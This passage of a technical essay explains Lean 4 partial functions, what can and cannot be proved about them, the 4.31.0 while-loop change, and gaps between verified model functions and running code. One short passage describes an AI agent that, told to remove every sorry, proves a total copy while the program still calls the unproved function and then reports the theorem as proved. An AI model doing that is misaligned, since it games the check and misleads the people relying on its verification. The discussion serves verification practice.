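The `have` line applies the equation to `true`, which gives `bad true = !bad true`. `revert` moves this equation into the goal, which is now to prove that the equation implies `False`. `cases` then splits on the two possible values of `bad true`. If the value is `true`, the equation becomes `true = false`, and if it is `false`, `false = true`. Lean's simplifier, `simp`, refutes both.

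Requiring the result type to have a value doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that a function from `Bool` to `Bool` exists, but none of the four such functions satisfies the equation.

Total functions avoid the problem because Lean proves their equations from a version it has rebuilt without recursion. A partial function has no such version, so Lean could supply its equation only as an axiom.

### Which equations would be safe?

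An endless loop doesn't always make the equation contradictory. Horațiu Cheval asked Bradley what it would look like to reason about a function like this one:

```lean
partial def climb (n : Nat) : Nat := climb (n + 1)
```

Every constant function satisfies the equation for `climb`, `climb n = climb (n + 1)`. If we could use it in Lean, we could prove that all the results of `climb` are equal, but not which number they equal. The equation for Hamelin's `partial_fun`, which loops only at 2, is also harmless, because the identity function satisfies it.

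Granting an equation is safe if at least one function satisfies it. A function that always terminates passes this test, since the results it computes satisfy its own equation. For other functions the question can be very hard. Kevin Buzzard suggested looking at the Collatz process, which halves a number if it is even, replaces it by 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. This function counts the steps:

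```lean
partial def steps (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n = 1 then 0
  else 1 + steps (if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1)
```

`steps 10` is 6, because the process goes through 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. But 0 is even and half of 0 is 0, so the equation at 0 is `steps 0 = 1 + steps 0`, which implies 0 = 1. A programmer thinking only of positive numbers could easily miss this. When Aaron Liu ran a similar function on 0, it overflowed the stack.

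Even if 0 is excluded, the equation may have no solution. Suppose that the process never reaches 1 from some positive n. Applying the equation k times gives `steps n = k + steps m`, where m is the number reached after k steps. `steps n` would then have to be at least k for every k, which is impossible for a natural number. The equation therefore has a solution on the positive numbers only if the process always reaches 1, which is the Collatz conjecture. Lean couldn't safely accept the equation without a proof of the conjecture.

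No algorithm can make this decision for every function. For any program, we can write an equation that sets `f n` to 0 if the program has halted within n steps and to `1 + f (n + 1)` otherwise. By the same argument, this equation has a solution exactly when the program eventually halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide halting for all programs.

Lean therefore does not provide the equation for any partial function. Programmers who can show that an equation is safe must use other features to get it.

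### The cost to functions that terminate

Bradley's own example was a function that plainly terminates:

```lean
partial def silly (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n else silly (n + 1)

def silly' (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n else silly (n + 1)
```

`silly` returns an even number unchanged and rounds an odd number up to the next even one. It calls itself at most once. `silly'` has the same body, so its last call goes to `silly` and it isn't recursive. Bradley asked whether a future version of Lean could prove `silly = silly'`. This equation is the defining equation of `silly` in another form, so nobody can prove it at present.

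`silly'` is an ordinary definition, which Lean can unfold, so some facts about it are provable:

```lean
example : silly' 4 = 4 := by simp [silly']
example : silly' 3 = silly 4 := by simp [silly']
```

The first proof never reaches the partial call, while the second gets stuck there. The compiled program returns 4 for `silly' 3`, but proving that would require `silly 4 = 4`, which we can't prove without the missing equation.

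Cheval pointed out that `silly` is total and suggested `n % 2` as the termination measure. The measure is 1 for an odd number and 0 for an even one, so it decreases at the only recursive call. If `silly` were an ordinary `def`, Lean could prove `silly 3 = 4`. Miller said people are expected not to mark such functions `partial`.

That advice doesn't help someone using another person's library, a situation Marcus Rossel called "just bad luck". Bradley asked whether a user could attach a termination proof to an existing opaque function. Miller replied that Lean has no mechanism for turning an opaque constant into a definition.

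### An opaque constant behaves like a variable

The Lean Language Reference calls the equational theory of partial functions "very weak". We can work out exactly how weak it is.

Let f be a partial function of type A → B, and let T(f) be some statement about it. Suppose that p is a proof of the statement:

Γ, f : A → B ⊢ p : T(f)

While checking p, the kernel could in principle do two things with the name f: look up its type or unfold it. It can't unfold f, because f is opaque. A variable g of type A → B also has a type and nothing to unfold, so every step that the kernel accepts for f would also be acceptable for g. Replacing f by g throughout the proof gives

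Γ, g : A → B ⊢ p[g/f] : T(g)

The proof no longer depends on which function g is, so we can make g an argument:

Γ ⊢ (fun g => p[g/f]) : ∀ g : A → B, T(g)

If p relies on other definitions that mention f, as `answerUser` mentions `nextPrime`, we first rewrite them to take g as an extra argument.

The converse is immediate, because a proof that works for every function of type A → B also works for f. So **Lean can prove a statement about a partial function f if and only if it can prove the same statement about every function of f's type**, provided nobody has added an axiom about f.

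The previous section used a similar replacement to show that a partial function adds no new theorems about anything else. Here the statement may mention the function, so the replacement has to change the statement as well as the proof.

The principle lets us show that a statement about f is unprovable by finding one function of the same type for which Lean can prove the statement false. That function doesn't have to resemble the code of f.

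### What Lean can't prove about `nextPrime`

`nextPrime` adds 1 to its argument at least once before returning, so its result is always larger than its argument. Lean can't prove this:

```lean
∀ n, n < nextPrime n
```

If Lean could prove the principle, it could also prove that n < g n for every function g from natural numbers to natural numbers and every n. If g always returns 0 and n is 0, this gives 0 < 0, which Lean can refute.

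Lean can't disprove the statement either. A disproof would show that for every function g, n < g n fails for some n. But Lean can prove that n < n + 1 for every n, so the successor function is a counterexample. Unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, the statement is therefore *independent*, meaning that Lean can neither prove nor disprove it.

Restricting the claim to a single input doesn't help. `7 < nextPrime 7` becomes 7 < 0, which is false, if `nextPrime` is the constant zero function, and 7 < 8, which is true, if it is the successor function.

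The same method works for other facts about the compiled function. Everything in the first column of this table is true if g is the function that the program runs:

| Statement about g | A function for which it is false | A function for which it is true |
|---|---|---|
| n < g n for every n | always returns 0 | returns n + 1 |
| g 7 = 11 | always returns 0 | always returns 11 |
| `isPrime` accepts g n for every n | always returns 4 | always returns 2 |
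| g 8 = g 9 | returns n + 1 | always returns 0 |
| g satisfies the defining equation of `nextPrime` | always returns 0 | returns the least number above n that `isPrime` accepts |

Each function in the middle column rules out a proof, and each one in the last column rules out a disproof. The last function in the bottom row exists because there are infinitely many primes, so adding the defining equation of `nextPrime` as an axiom would be consistent, unlike adding the equation of `bad`.

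`nextPrime 7` can have a definite value in Lean's logic even though the statement `nextPrime 7 = 11` is independent. Lean can prove that `nextPrime 7` either equals 11 or doesn't, because this is true of any natural number, but it can't prove which.

Most of the theorems people want to prove about programs are lost. If a function that sorts lists of numbers is partial, nobody can prove that its output is in order, because some function of the same type always returns the list `[2, 1]`. It is also impossible to prove that the output contains the same elements as the input, because another function of that type always returns the empty list. Nobody can even prove that sorting the empty list gives the empty list. A correct partial sorting function has the same provable properties as a partial function that returns its input unchanged.

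Having the same code doesn't make two partial functions provably equal. Suppose `nextPrimeCopy` has the same body as `nextPrime`, apart from the name in the recursive call. In the logic, the two are separate opaque constants of type `Nat → Nat`. A proof that they are equal would also prove that any two functions of that type are equal, so there is no such proof. Someone who tidies up a partial function therefore can't prove that the new version behaves like the old one.

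### What survives

The theorems about a partial function that survive are those Lean can prove for every function of the same type. Some are less trivial than this suggests.

One is that equal inputs give equal outputs. `nextPrime (2 + 2) = nextPrime 4` is provable by `rfl`, because the kernel can compute the argument even though it can't compute the call. If the arguments are equal for a less obvious reason, we can rewrite one into the other:

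```lean
example (a b : Nat) : nextPrime (a + b) = nextPrime (b + a) := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm]
```

This is often enough to reason about code that calls a partial function. The Lean Language Reference follows `answerUser` with a second function that builds the same message differently:

```lean
def answerOtherUser (n : Nat) : String :=
  String.intercalate " "
    ["The", "next", "prime", "is", toString (nextPrime n)]

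theorem answer_eq_other : answerUser = answerOtherUser := by rfl
```

`answerUser` inserts the number into a sentence, and `answerOtherUser` joins a list of words with spaces. The kernel unfolds both functions and evaluates the string operations. Both sides become the same opening words followed by `toString (nextPrime n)`, so the kernel can confirm they are equal without computing `nextPrime n`. The theorem would still hold if both functions called some other function of type `Nat → Nat` instead.

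Lean can also prove that every message from `answerUser` starts with "The next prime is", but not that `answerUser 7` ends with "11", because that depends on what `nextPrime` returns.

If the result type has only a few values, we can sometimes check every possibility. For any function f from `Bool` to `Bool`, applying f three times gives the same result as applying it once. The function might return its argument, negate it, always return `true` or always return `false`, and the claim holds in all four cases. So Lean can prove

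bad (bad (bad true)) = bad true

although no call to `bad` ever returns.

Lean can even prove that `bad` doesn't satisfy its own defining equation:

```lean
example : bad true ≠ !bad true := by
  cases bad true <;> simp
```

Here `bad` is the partial function. The proof uses no axiom about it and works because no Boolean equals its own negation. The theorem contradicts the line of code that defines `bad`, but the logic stays consistent because the kernel discarded that line after checking its type.

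Facts that the result type guarantees also survive. In Herklotz (2024), in *Creating opaque definition for the kernel*, Yann Herklotz guessed that nobody could prove any properties of an opaque constant. Böving replied that many are provable, but none that concern the definition. He gave the example of an opaque constant of type `Fin 10`, the type of natural numbers below 10. The same applies to a partial function:

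```lean
partial def roll (n : Nat) : Fin 10 := roll (n + 1)

example (n : Nat) : (roll n).val < 10 := (roll n).isLt
```

Each value of `Fin 10` consists of a number and a proof that the number is below 10, and `isLt` extracts the proof. The theorem holds for every function whose result type is `Fin 10`, including this one, which never returns. Programmers can put much stronger specifications into a result type in the same way. This didn't solve Herklotz's problem, because the properties that mattered there came from computing with the definition.

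Finally, people can prove theorems that take the missing equation as a hypothesis:

```lean
example
    (h : ∀ n, silly n = if n % 2 = 0 then n else silly (n + 1)) :
    silly 3 = 4 := by
  simp [h 3, h 4]
```

`h 3` turns `silly 3` into `silly 4`, and `h 4` turns that into 4. The whole statement, including its hypothesis, is true of every function from natural numbers to natural numbers, so the principle allows it. But it doesn't establish `silly 3 = 4`, because nobody can prove `h` for the partial function. With `bad`, a theorem of this form would be worthless, because anything follows from its false hypothesis.

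### Native evaluation

Native evaluation can prove some of the lost facts. According to Lean's API documentation, it compiles a Boolean expression without free variables, runs it, and, if the result is `true`, adds an axiom that the expression equals `true`. Unlike an ordinary theorem, one proved this way requires trust in the compiler. Olšák (2025), in *possible semantics for partial functions*, used `native_decide` to prove `(f 5).1 = 5`, where `f` is a partial function that returns a pair with its argument as the first component. `native_decide` can prove `nextPrime 7 = 11` in the same way. The governing principle doesn't rule this out, because the proof now depends on an axiom about the function. If the call never returns, Lean adds no axiom, as Mario Carneiro explained in the same discussion. The method also can't prove `n < nextPrime n` for every n, since no program run checks infinitely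 many inputs. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such computation since version 4.29.0, and each appears in the axiom report under a name containing `_native`. Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, gives the example `bv_axiomCheck._native.bv_decide.ax_1_5`, which replaced two general axioms, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`, in the report for one theorem.

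## Which ordinary Lean code has been partial without saying so?

A function that calls a partial function doesn't have to be marked `partial` itself, so a program can depend on a partial function even if the word `partial` appears nowhere in its source. Until June 2026, every program with a `while` or `repeat` loop depended on one in this way.

### The partial function behind `while`

This is the infinite loop from which Gallicchio tried to derive `False` in October 2022:

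```lean
def infLoop := fun () => Id.run do
  let mut x := 0
  while true do
    x := x + 1
  return x
```

`let mut` declares a variable that later lines can change, and `Id.run` turns the block of imperative code into an ordinary function without side effects. `infLoop` is a plain `def` that doesn't call itself. `#print axioms infLoop` gives no warning either, because an opaque constant isn't an axiom.

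Lean's logic has no loops, so the elaborator translates `while` into a call to a library function. It collects the mutable variables into a single *state*, and turns the condition and the body into a function `f` that makes one pass through the loop. `f` returns `.yield` with a new state if the loop should continue, or `.done` with a final state if it should stop. The library function keeps calling `f`. Leaving out some details, it used to look like this:

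```lean
partial def loop [Monad m] (f : Unit → β → m (ForInStep β))
    (b : β) : m β := do
  match ← f () b with
  | .done b'  => pure b'
  | .yield b' => loop f b'
```

Its full name was `Lean.Loop.forIn.loop`. It was a helper inside `Lean.Loop.forIn`, much as `go` was a helper inside `findPrime`.

Gallicchio planned to prove `infLoop () = infLoop () + 1`, which would have given a contradiction because no natural number equals its own successor. The proof unfolded `infLoop` and then `Lean.Loop.forIn`, but got stuck at `Lean.Loop.forIn.loop`. Gallicchio saw no easy way to discover that a function relied on a partial one, other than trying to prove something about it.

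Unfolding the helper wouldn't have produced a contradiction anyway. If we leave out `f`, the equation for this loop is `loop x = loop (x + 1)`, which has the same form as the harmless equation for `climb` and doesn't imply that the result equals its own successor.

### Why loops can usually have their equation back

It is safe to assume the equation for any loop that has no side effects and whose result type has a value. Let d be a value of that type, and let L(s) be the loop's result when started from state s, or d if it runs forever. If one pass takes s to s′, the loop finishes from s exactly when it finishes from s′, and with the same result, so L(s) = L(s′). If the pass stops with a result, L(s) is that result. L therefore satisfies the loop's equation whether or not the loop finishes.

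This works because a loop returns the result of its remaining passes unchanged. The Collatz function `steps` adds 1 to the result of its recursive call, so its equation could fail.

Side effects can bring the problem back. Suppose a monad attaches a count to every result and adds up the counts when computations run in sequence. A loop that adds 1 to the count on every pass and never stops would need a total count c with c = 1 + c. No natural number satisfies this, so the loop's defining equation can't hold in every monad.

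### From proposal to release

In February 2025, Arnez pointed out in *open `Lean.Loop` / `repeat` and `while` notation to proofs* that for most monads the library could define its loop function so that the missing equation is provable. The equation states that running a loop from some state means making one pass, then returning the final state if the pass ends the loop, or running the loop again from the new state if it continues. Arnez included a working version and an example proof about a loop in a more complicated monad.

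That November, Bentkamp (2025) asked in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)* whether anyone was working on the problem, and offered to contribute a second definition of the loop function. (`mvcgen` is Lean's tactic for verifying imperative programs.) Paul Reichert replied that he was planning a mechanism that would let programmers supply termination proofs after defining a function, but that he wasn't yet certain it would work with the compiler. He also believed that Sebastian Graf was considering a `while ... decreasing` syntax, with the termination proof written into the loop. Graf said that Lean's handling of well-founded recursion would have to change first. He thought the second quarter of 2026 was realistic if the organisation that develops Lean decided to take on the work.

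Lean 4.31.0 came out on 13 June 2026, within that quarter. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), `while` and `repeat` loops now expand to a new function, `whileM`, and existing programs need no changes. The release didn't add the `decreasing` syntax. The termination argument goes into the proof instead, so programmers can still write loops that never end and run loops that nobody has verified.

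Lean's *Init.While* gives the type of the new function. With the universe levels left out, it is:

```lean
def whileM [Monad m] [Nonempty β]
    (f : α → m (α ⊕ β)) (a : α) : m β
```

`f` runs one pass of the loop. If it returns `.inl a'`, the loop continues from `a'`, and if it returns `.inr b`, the loop stops and returns `b`. The assumption `Nonempty β` ensures that even a loop that never stops can have a value in the logic, as `d` did above.

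`whileM` is an ordinary definition, and Lean's library includes a one-step unfolding lemma for it. The release notes call the lemma `whileM_eq`, but another change in the same release made that name internal. Users need to cite `whileM_eq_of_monadTail` instead, which they can import from *Init.Internal.Order.While*. The same file contains a version for `Lean.Loop.forIn`, the equation Arnez wanted.

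The lemma applies only to monads with an instance of the `MonadTail` class. Lean uses that instance to construct a function that satisfies the loop's equation, and the lemma's proof relies on that function. The counting monad can't have such an instance if it obeys the usual monad laws, because the loop's equation may have no solution in that monad.

Compiled programs run a private function, `whileM.erased`, instead of `whileM`, so a theorem about a loop applies to the running program only if the two functions behave the same way.

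### What a proof about a loop needs

A `for x in xs` loop over a list or an array needs no termination argument from the user, because it ends when the collection does. The first example in Lean's *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* is a `for` loop that adds up an array of numbers. To prove it correct, the user supplies an *invariant*, a statement that stays true from one pass to the next. In this example, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the elements read so far. `mvcgen` then generates goals to show that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the desired result at the end. Lean's automation proves all three.

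A `while` loop may not end, so the user has to supply a measure too. The rule in Lean's *Std.Internal.Do.Triple.SpecLemmas* takes these two ingredients:

- a measure μ, which assigns a natural number to every state
- an invariant with two parts: I(s), for a loop that is still running in state s, and J(s), for a loop that has finished in state s

The user must then prove three statements:

1. I holds for the initial state.
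2. If I(s) holds and a pass continues with s′, then μ(s′) < μ(s) and I(s′) holds.
3. If I(s) holds and a pass stops with s′, then J(s′) holds.

The rule's conclusion is that J holds for the final state. If the code can throw exceptions, the user also states what must be true when it does.

For a loop without side effects, we can prove this by induction on the measure μ. Suppose I(s) holds. If the next pass stops, statement 3 gives J. If it continues with s′, the unfolding lemma shows that the loop has the same result from s as from s′. Since μ(s′) is smaller than μ(s) and I(s′) holds, the induction hypothesis gives J for that result.

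For an ordinary `while` loop, J(s) can be I(s) together with the negation of the loop's condition.

### A worked example

This function doubles a number with a loop:

```lean
def doubleLoop (n : Nat) : Nat := Id.run do
  let mut i := n
  let mut acc := 0
  while i > 0 do
    i := i - 1
    acc := acc + 2
  return acc
```

We want to prove that `doubleLoop n = 2 * n`. The state consists of `i` and `acc`. For n = 3, the loop goes through these states:

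| `i` | `acc` | `acc + 2 * i` |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first column decreases at every pass and the last never changes, so we take `i` as the measure and `acc + 2 * i = 2 * n` as I. For J we add that `i > 0` is false, which for a natural number means `i = 0`.

At the start, `i` is n and `acc` is 0, so I says that 0 + 2n = 2n, which is true.

If the loop continues, then `i > 0`. The new value of `i` is i − 1, which is less than i. The new value of `acc + 2 * i` is

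(acc + 2) + 2(i − 1) = acc + 2i = 2n,

so I still holds. This step uses `i > 0`, because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero and 0 − 1 is 0.

If the loop stops, the state doesn't change, so I still holds, and the condition `i > 0` has just failed. That gives J.

The rule implies that J holds for the final state. Substituting `i = 0` into `acc + 2 * i = 2 * n` gives `acc = 2 * n`, and the function returns `acc`.

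### If nobody supplies a measure

The rule would be unsound without the measure. For `infLoop`, we could let I be true of every state and J false of every state. Statement 3 would hold automatically because the loop never stops, and statement 2 would also hold automatically without the measure. We could then use the rule to conclude that J holds for the result of `infLoop`, which would prove `False`.

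The unfolding lemma doesn't need a measure and is enough to follow the loop through any fixed number of passes. Unfolding the loop four times proves `doubleLoop 3 = 6`, because three passes change the state and `i` is 0 on the fourth. A user can also do the induction by hand instead of using the rule.

`infLoop` has no measure, so the lemma doesn't determine its result. A server designed to loop forever has no measure either, so we can't use this rule to verify it.

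### Library functions with partial helpers

A library function can also depend on a partial function that its users never see. In *Proving properties of partial functions*, Salwen (2022) describes trying to solve some Advent of Code programming puzzles in Lean and prove the solutions correct. `String.split`, which cuts a string into pieces, blocked the proofs because its helper was marked `partial`.

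The helper, `String.splitAux`, always terminates because each call moves closer to the end of the string. Jason Rute said that the library marked it `partial` for expediency. That hid its body from proofs, so nobody could prove that splitting `"a b"` at the space gives `["a", "b"]` without native evaluation, since another function of the same type could always return the empty list.

Sebastian Ullrich advised against learning to prove things with Lean's strings, because the developers had optimised them for programming. He suggested that Salwen write a new `split` that works on lists of characters. Proofs about that function are possible, but they don't apply to programs that call `String.split`.

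Salwen wanted to write programs in the usual way and prove facts about them afterwards, and asked for a general mechanism so that nobody would have to rewrite every partial function. Mario Carneiro agreed that `partial` was an incomplete feature, good enough for writing programs but not for verifying them. He said people knew how to build a better version, but it would take a lot of work. In the meantime, he asked users to report the functions that blocked them. Searching the source for `partial` finds every function marked that way, but doesn't show which ones matter to people writing proofs.

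The developers have since removed this obstacle. In Lean's *Init.Data.String.Legacy*, `String.splitAux` is an ordinary definition marked `irreducible`, and proofs can use its defining equation. The old splitting function is now legacy, and the documentation directs users to a new `String.split`.

Once a function has a defining equation, someone still has to prove useful theorems from it. That work has continued in 2026. The Lean 4.31.0 release notes list the verification of `String.dropWhile` and `String.takeWhile`, which drop or keep the characters at the start of a string for as long as they pass a test. According to The Lean Language Reference, the developers fixed a mismatch in version 4.34.0 between the logical definition and the compiled code of `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, which copies part of a string. A string function can therefore have an equation in the logic and still behave differently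 when it runs.

### The same program in different versions of Lean

Lean projects usually pin their Lean version in a `lean-toolchain` file, and that version can determine whether a proof about a program with a `while` loop is possible. Before 4.31.0, the loop inside `doubleLoop` was an opaque constant, so proofs could use only its type. Another function of the same type returns the initial state, which would make `doubleLoop 3` equal to 0. `doubleLoop 3 = 6` is therefore unprovable in older versions without native evaluation, while in 4.31.0 the result can be proved for every n.

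This matters for benchmarks that ask a language model to write a program and prove it correct. In Lean 4.30 or earlier, a model that writes a correct `while` loop can't prove what the loop computes. It has to use a `for` loop with a fixed limit, or a recursive function that Lean accepts as total. In a newer version, the model could submit the same `while` loop with a valid proof. A low score on an older version may therefore partly reflect how the model wrote its loops rather than how well it proves theorems, and scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

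Upgrading Lean can also break working proofs. Lean (2026) lists two relevant changes in version 4.32.0, released on 13 July: a new elaborator for imperative code became the default, and loop invariants changed their types. The name of the new loop function also depends on the version, since the official build of Lean's *Init.While* calls it `repeatM` instead of `whileM`. In 4.34.0 the developers changed the form of invariants for `for` loops again and added an experimental syntax for writing them inside the program. They scheduled a major release of `vcgen`, their newer verification tactic, for 4.35.0. A model trained on earlier examples may write a correct program and a sound argument for it, and still fail because the proof uses a name or an invariant format that has changed.

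## How can a program carry a valid proof while unproved code runs?

A programmer who can't prove a theorem about a partial function can write a total *model function* that does the same job and prove the theorem about that instead. If the compiled program still calls the partial function, that one is called the *runtime function*. Lean checks both definitions and the proof, but it doesn't check that the two functions agree.

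### A verified sum that comes out wrong

```lean
def sumTo : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => sumTo n + (n + 1)

theorem two_mul_sumTo (n : Nat) : 2 * sumTo n = n * (n + 1) := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ n ih =>
    simp only [sumTo, Nat.mul_add, Nat.add_mul, ih]
    omega
```

`sumTo n` adds the numbers from 1 to n, and the theorem is the usual formula for that sum, doubled to avoid a division. When n is 0, both sides are 0. For n + 1, the left side is 2 · `sumTo n` + 2(n + 1). By the induction hypothesis, this equals n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1), which is (n + 1)(n + 2).

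`sumTo` has a practical drawback. It can't do its addition until the inner call returns, so a large n leaves a large number of unfinished calls on the stack. A programmer may prefer a version that carries the running total along as an argument:

```lean
partial def sumToFast (n acc : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then acc else sumToFast (n - 1) (acc + n)

def main : IO Unit :=
  IO.println (sumToFast 10 0)
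```

The calls go `sumToFast 10 0`, `sumToFast 9 10`, `sumToFast 8 19` and so on, down to `sumToFast 1 54`. That call stops because 1 ≤ 1 and returns 54 without adding the final 1, so the program prints 54. By the theorem, 2 · `sumTo 10` is 110, so `sumTo 10` is 55.

Every proof here is valid. The formula holds for `sumTo`, and the body of `sumToFast` has the right type. But no theorem mentions `sumToFast`, so its bug doesn't contradict anything Lean has checked.

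An attempt to prove that the functions agree would have exposed the bug. Lean can probably accept `sumToFast` without the keyword, since its stopping test is a proposition about numbers. The author could then try to prove

`sumToFast n acc = acc + sumTo n`.

The theorem has to say that the function returns `acc + sumTo n` for every value of `acc`, because `acc` changes at each call and an induction with `acc` fixed at 0 gets stuck. This is false for the uncorrected function, which returns `acc` at n = 1 instead of `acc + 1`. If the author corrects the function to stop at 0, the theorem can be proved by induction on n. The base case is `acc = acc + 0`. For n + 1, the function calls itself with n and `acc + (n + 1)`, which by the induction hypothesis gives `acc + (n + 1) + sumTo n`.

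This extra generalisation makes verification harder. *P$^{3}$* (2026), a paper on planning a program and its proof together, compares two Lean implementations that compute the same value. The shorter and more idiomatic one is much harder to verify, because its proof first needs an invariant about an accumulator.

### Assuming that the functions agree

An author who notices the gap may try to close it like this:

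```lean
theorem sumToFast_formula
    (h : ∀ n, sumToFast n 0 = sumTo n) (n : Nat) :
    2 * sumToFast n 0 = n * (n + 1) := by
  rw [h, two_mul_sumTo]
```

This theorem does mention the runtime function and has the conclusion we want, but its hypothesis `h` is false of the compiled code for every n except 0.

Lean can neither prove nor refute `h`, as with the statements about `nextPrime`. Its logic allows `sumToFast` to be the function of its type that always returns 0, which makes `h` false at n = 1, where `sumTo` gives 1. It also allows `sumToFast` to be the function that returns `sumTo n + acc`, which makes `h` true.

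So `sumToFast_formula`, like the earlier conditional theorem about `silly`, never yields an unconditional result. A reader who looks only at the name and the conclusion could easily miss this. `#print axioms` doesn't list `h`, because `h` is part of the theorem's statement and isn't an axiom.

If the author instead declares `h` as an axiom, the logic stays consistent and Lean can prove `sumToFast 10 0 = 55`, although the program still prints 54. A contradiction appears only if someone also uses `native_decide` to prove `sumToFast 10 0 = 54`. Native evaluation can therefore refute `h`, although it couldn't prove `h` for a corrected `sumToFast`.

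### Putting the specification in the result type

A function's type can require its result to be correct. Here the result has to be a sorted permutation of the input, meaning a list with the same elements in increasing order:

```lean
abbrev SortedPerm (xs : List Nat) :=
  { ys : List Nat // ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ ys.Perm xs }

instance (xs : List Nat) : Nonempty (SortedPerm xs) :=
  ⟨⟨xs.mergeSort, ...⟩⟩  -- the library's proofs about mergeSort

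partial def sortLoop (xs : List Nat) : SortedPerm xs :=
  sortLoop xs

theorem sortLoop_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (sortLoop xs).val.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  (sortLoop xs).property.1
```

A value of `SortedPerm xs` is a list together with a proof that it is a sorted permutation of `xs`. The author can show that such a value exists for every `xs` by using `mergeSort`, a verified sort in Lean's library. Lean then accepts `sortLoop`, whose whole body is a call to itself. Running `sortLoop` therefore never calls `mergeSort` or sorts the list.

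`sortLoop_sorted` is valid, and we can prove much more. A list of natural numbers has only one sorted permutation, so the type leaves no choice about the result, and Lean can prove

`(sortLoop [3, 1, 2]).val = [1, 2, 3]`.

In the logic, `sortLoop` is a completely correct sorting function. In the compiled program, it never returns.

A theorem that "an output exists" doesn't rule this out. *BRIDGE* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model for a termination theorem stating "there is an output equal to `f x`". The term `⟨f x, rfl⟩` proves this for every Lean function `f`, including `sortLoop`. *WybeCoder* (2026) points out that such statements are trivial, in a discussion of the Clever benchmark, which also uses them. It argues that Lean functions are always total and that Lean has proved they terminate, but this overlooks partial functions, which are total only in the logic.

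A specification in the result type still guarantees that any result a call returns will meet it, but not that the call will return. Lean checks each branch of the body on the assumption that the recursive calls meet the specification. Suppose we gave `sumToFast` the result type `{ s : Nat // s = acc + sumTo n }`. The branch that returns `acc` when n ≤ 1 would need a proof of `acc = acc + sumTo n`. No such proof exists at n = 1, so Lean would reject the function even with the `partial` keyword.

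Programmers use such types in working code. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format. Its function `readExact` takes a number n and, unless it throws an exception, returns a byte array with a proof that its size is n. The program later uses that proof to show that a block isn't empty before reading its first byte. If `readExact` ran forever, that proof would still be valid, but the program would never reach the line that uses it.

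### How the gap opens by accident

This can happen unintentionally. An author writes a recursive function, and Lean rejects it with the message "fail to show termination". The Lean Language Reference prints the full error for the countdown function described earlier, whose only problem was a Boolean test. The suggested fixes are to prove the remaining goals, choose a different measure with `termination_by`, or write a tactic proof with `decreasing_by`. All of these take more work than adding the word `partial`, after which the program compiles and passes its tests.

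Later, the programmer wants to prove a theorem about the function, and `unfold` fails. Returning to the termination proof would reopen a problem that seemed solved, so it is often easier to write a new version that recurses on a smaller piece of its argument and prove the theorem about that. The build succeeds without `sorry`, but the program still calls the original function.

An AI agent can do the same, especially if it is told to make the build pass and remove every `sorry`, because the clean copy satisfies both instructions. If someone later asks whether the theorem has a proof, the agent can truthfully say yes.

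Agents sometimes prove the function that runs instead of a copy. ImperialViolet wrote the Zstandard program's table-building function by hand and asked several language models to prove it correct. They succeeded in about 20 minutes, but first had to change the function because its imperative style made proofs difficult. They proved four facts about the table, including that each symbol has exactly one state leading to any given next state. Because the models changed the function itself, the theorem applies to the function that the decompressor calls.

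### A translator that hides the partial part

*PastaLean* translates Python programs into Lean so that people can verify them, and it produces partial functions by design. One of the examples in *PastaLean* (2026) is a function that counts paths through a grid, using a recursive helper defined inside it. The helper's recursion heads towards a bound instead of working through a data structure, so Lean can't see that it terminates. The tool moves the helper out into a separate definition. Simplified, the output has this shape:

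```lean
private partial def countPathsDfs
    (i j : Int) (grid : List (List Int)) : Int :=
  ...  -- the recursive search

def countPaths (grid : List (List Int)) : Int :=
  countPathsDfs 0 0 grid
```

The alternative was to keep the helper in a `where` clause and mark the whole definition `partial`. According to *PastaLean*, this makes the outer function partial too, so it can no longer be unfolded. That conflicts with the older reports that Lean ignores the keyword on definitions that don't recurse. If *PastaLean* is right, both `findPrime` from the earlier example and its helper `go` are opaque. The paper describes the outer function as "both evaluable and provable" when the helper is defined outside it.

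Lean can unfold `countPaths grid` to `countPathsDfs 0 0 grid`, but it can't unfold the helper `countPathsDfs`, which does all the counting. In a proof, the helper could be any function of its type, so Lean can't prove that a particular grid has two paths or that an empty grid has none.

This is the closest documented case to the `sumTo` example, though it lacks the model function. Someone would complete the parallel by writing a total version of the search, proving it correct, and leaving `countPaths` calling the partial one.

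### Was lean-zip such a case?

*lean-zip* is a compression library whose developers widely advertised its proofs, and a tester later found bugs in it. De Moura (2026) reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Anthropic's model Claude convert the C library zlib to Lean with minimal guidance. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GiB, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. Slides from Lean (2026) show a newer form that replaces the fixed limit with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

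The decompressor can't be a partial function, because this theorem would then have to hold for every function of the same type, including one that always reports an error. The compressor can't be partial either, since the theorem would then have to hold for a compressor that turns all data into the same few bytes. Both could still call partial helpers, but only where the helper's result doesn't affect whether the round trip succeeds. For instance, a compressor might call a partial function to suggest where to look for repeated text, as long as it checked the suggestion before using it.

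The bugs were elsewhere. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment from April 2026. Its author removed the theorems, the documentation and the bindings to C code, and had Claude attack what was left. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to a target, for about 19 hours. In more than 105 million runs they found no memory errors in the Lean application code. They did find two bugs:

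- A memory overflow in Lean's own runtime, which is written in C++. A request for nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes made a size calculation wrap around to a small number, so the runtime allocated a tiny buffer and then read too much data into it.
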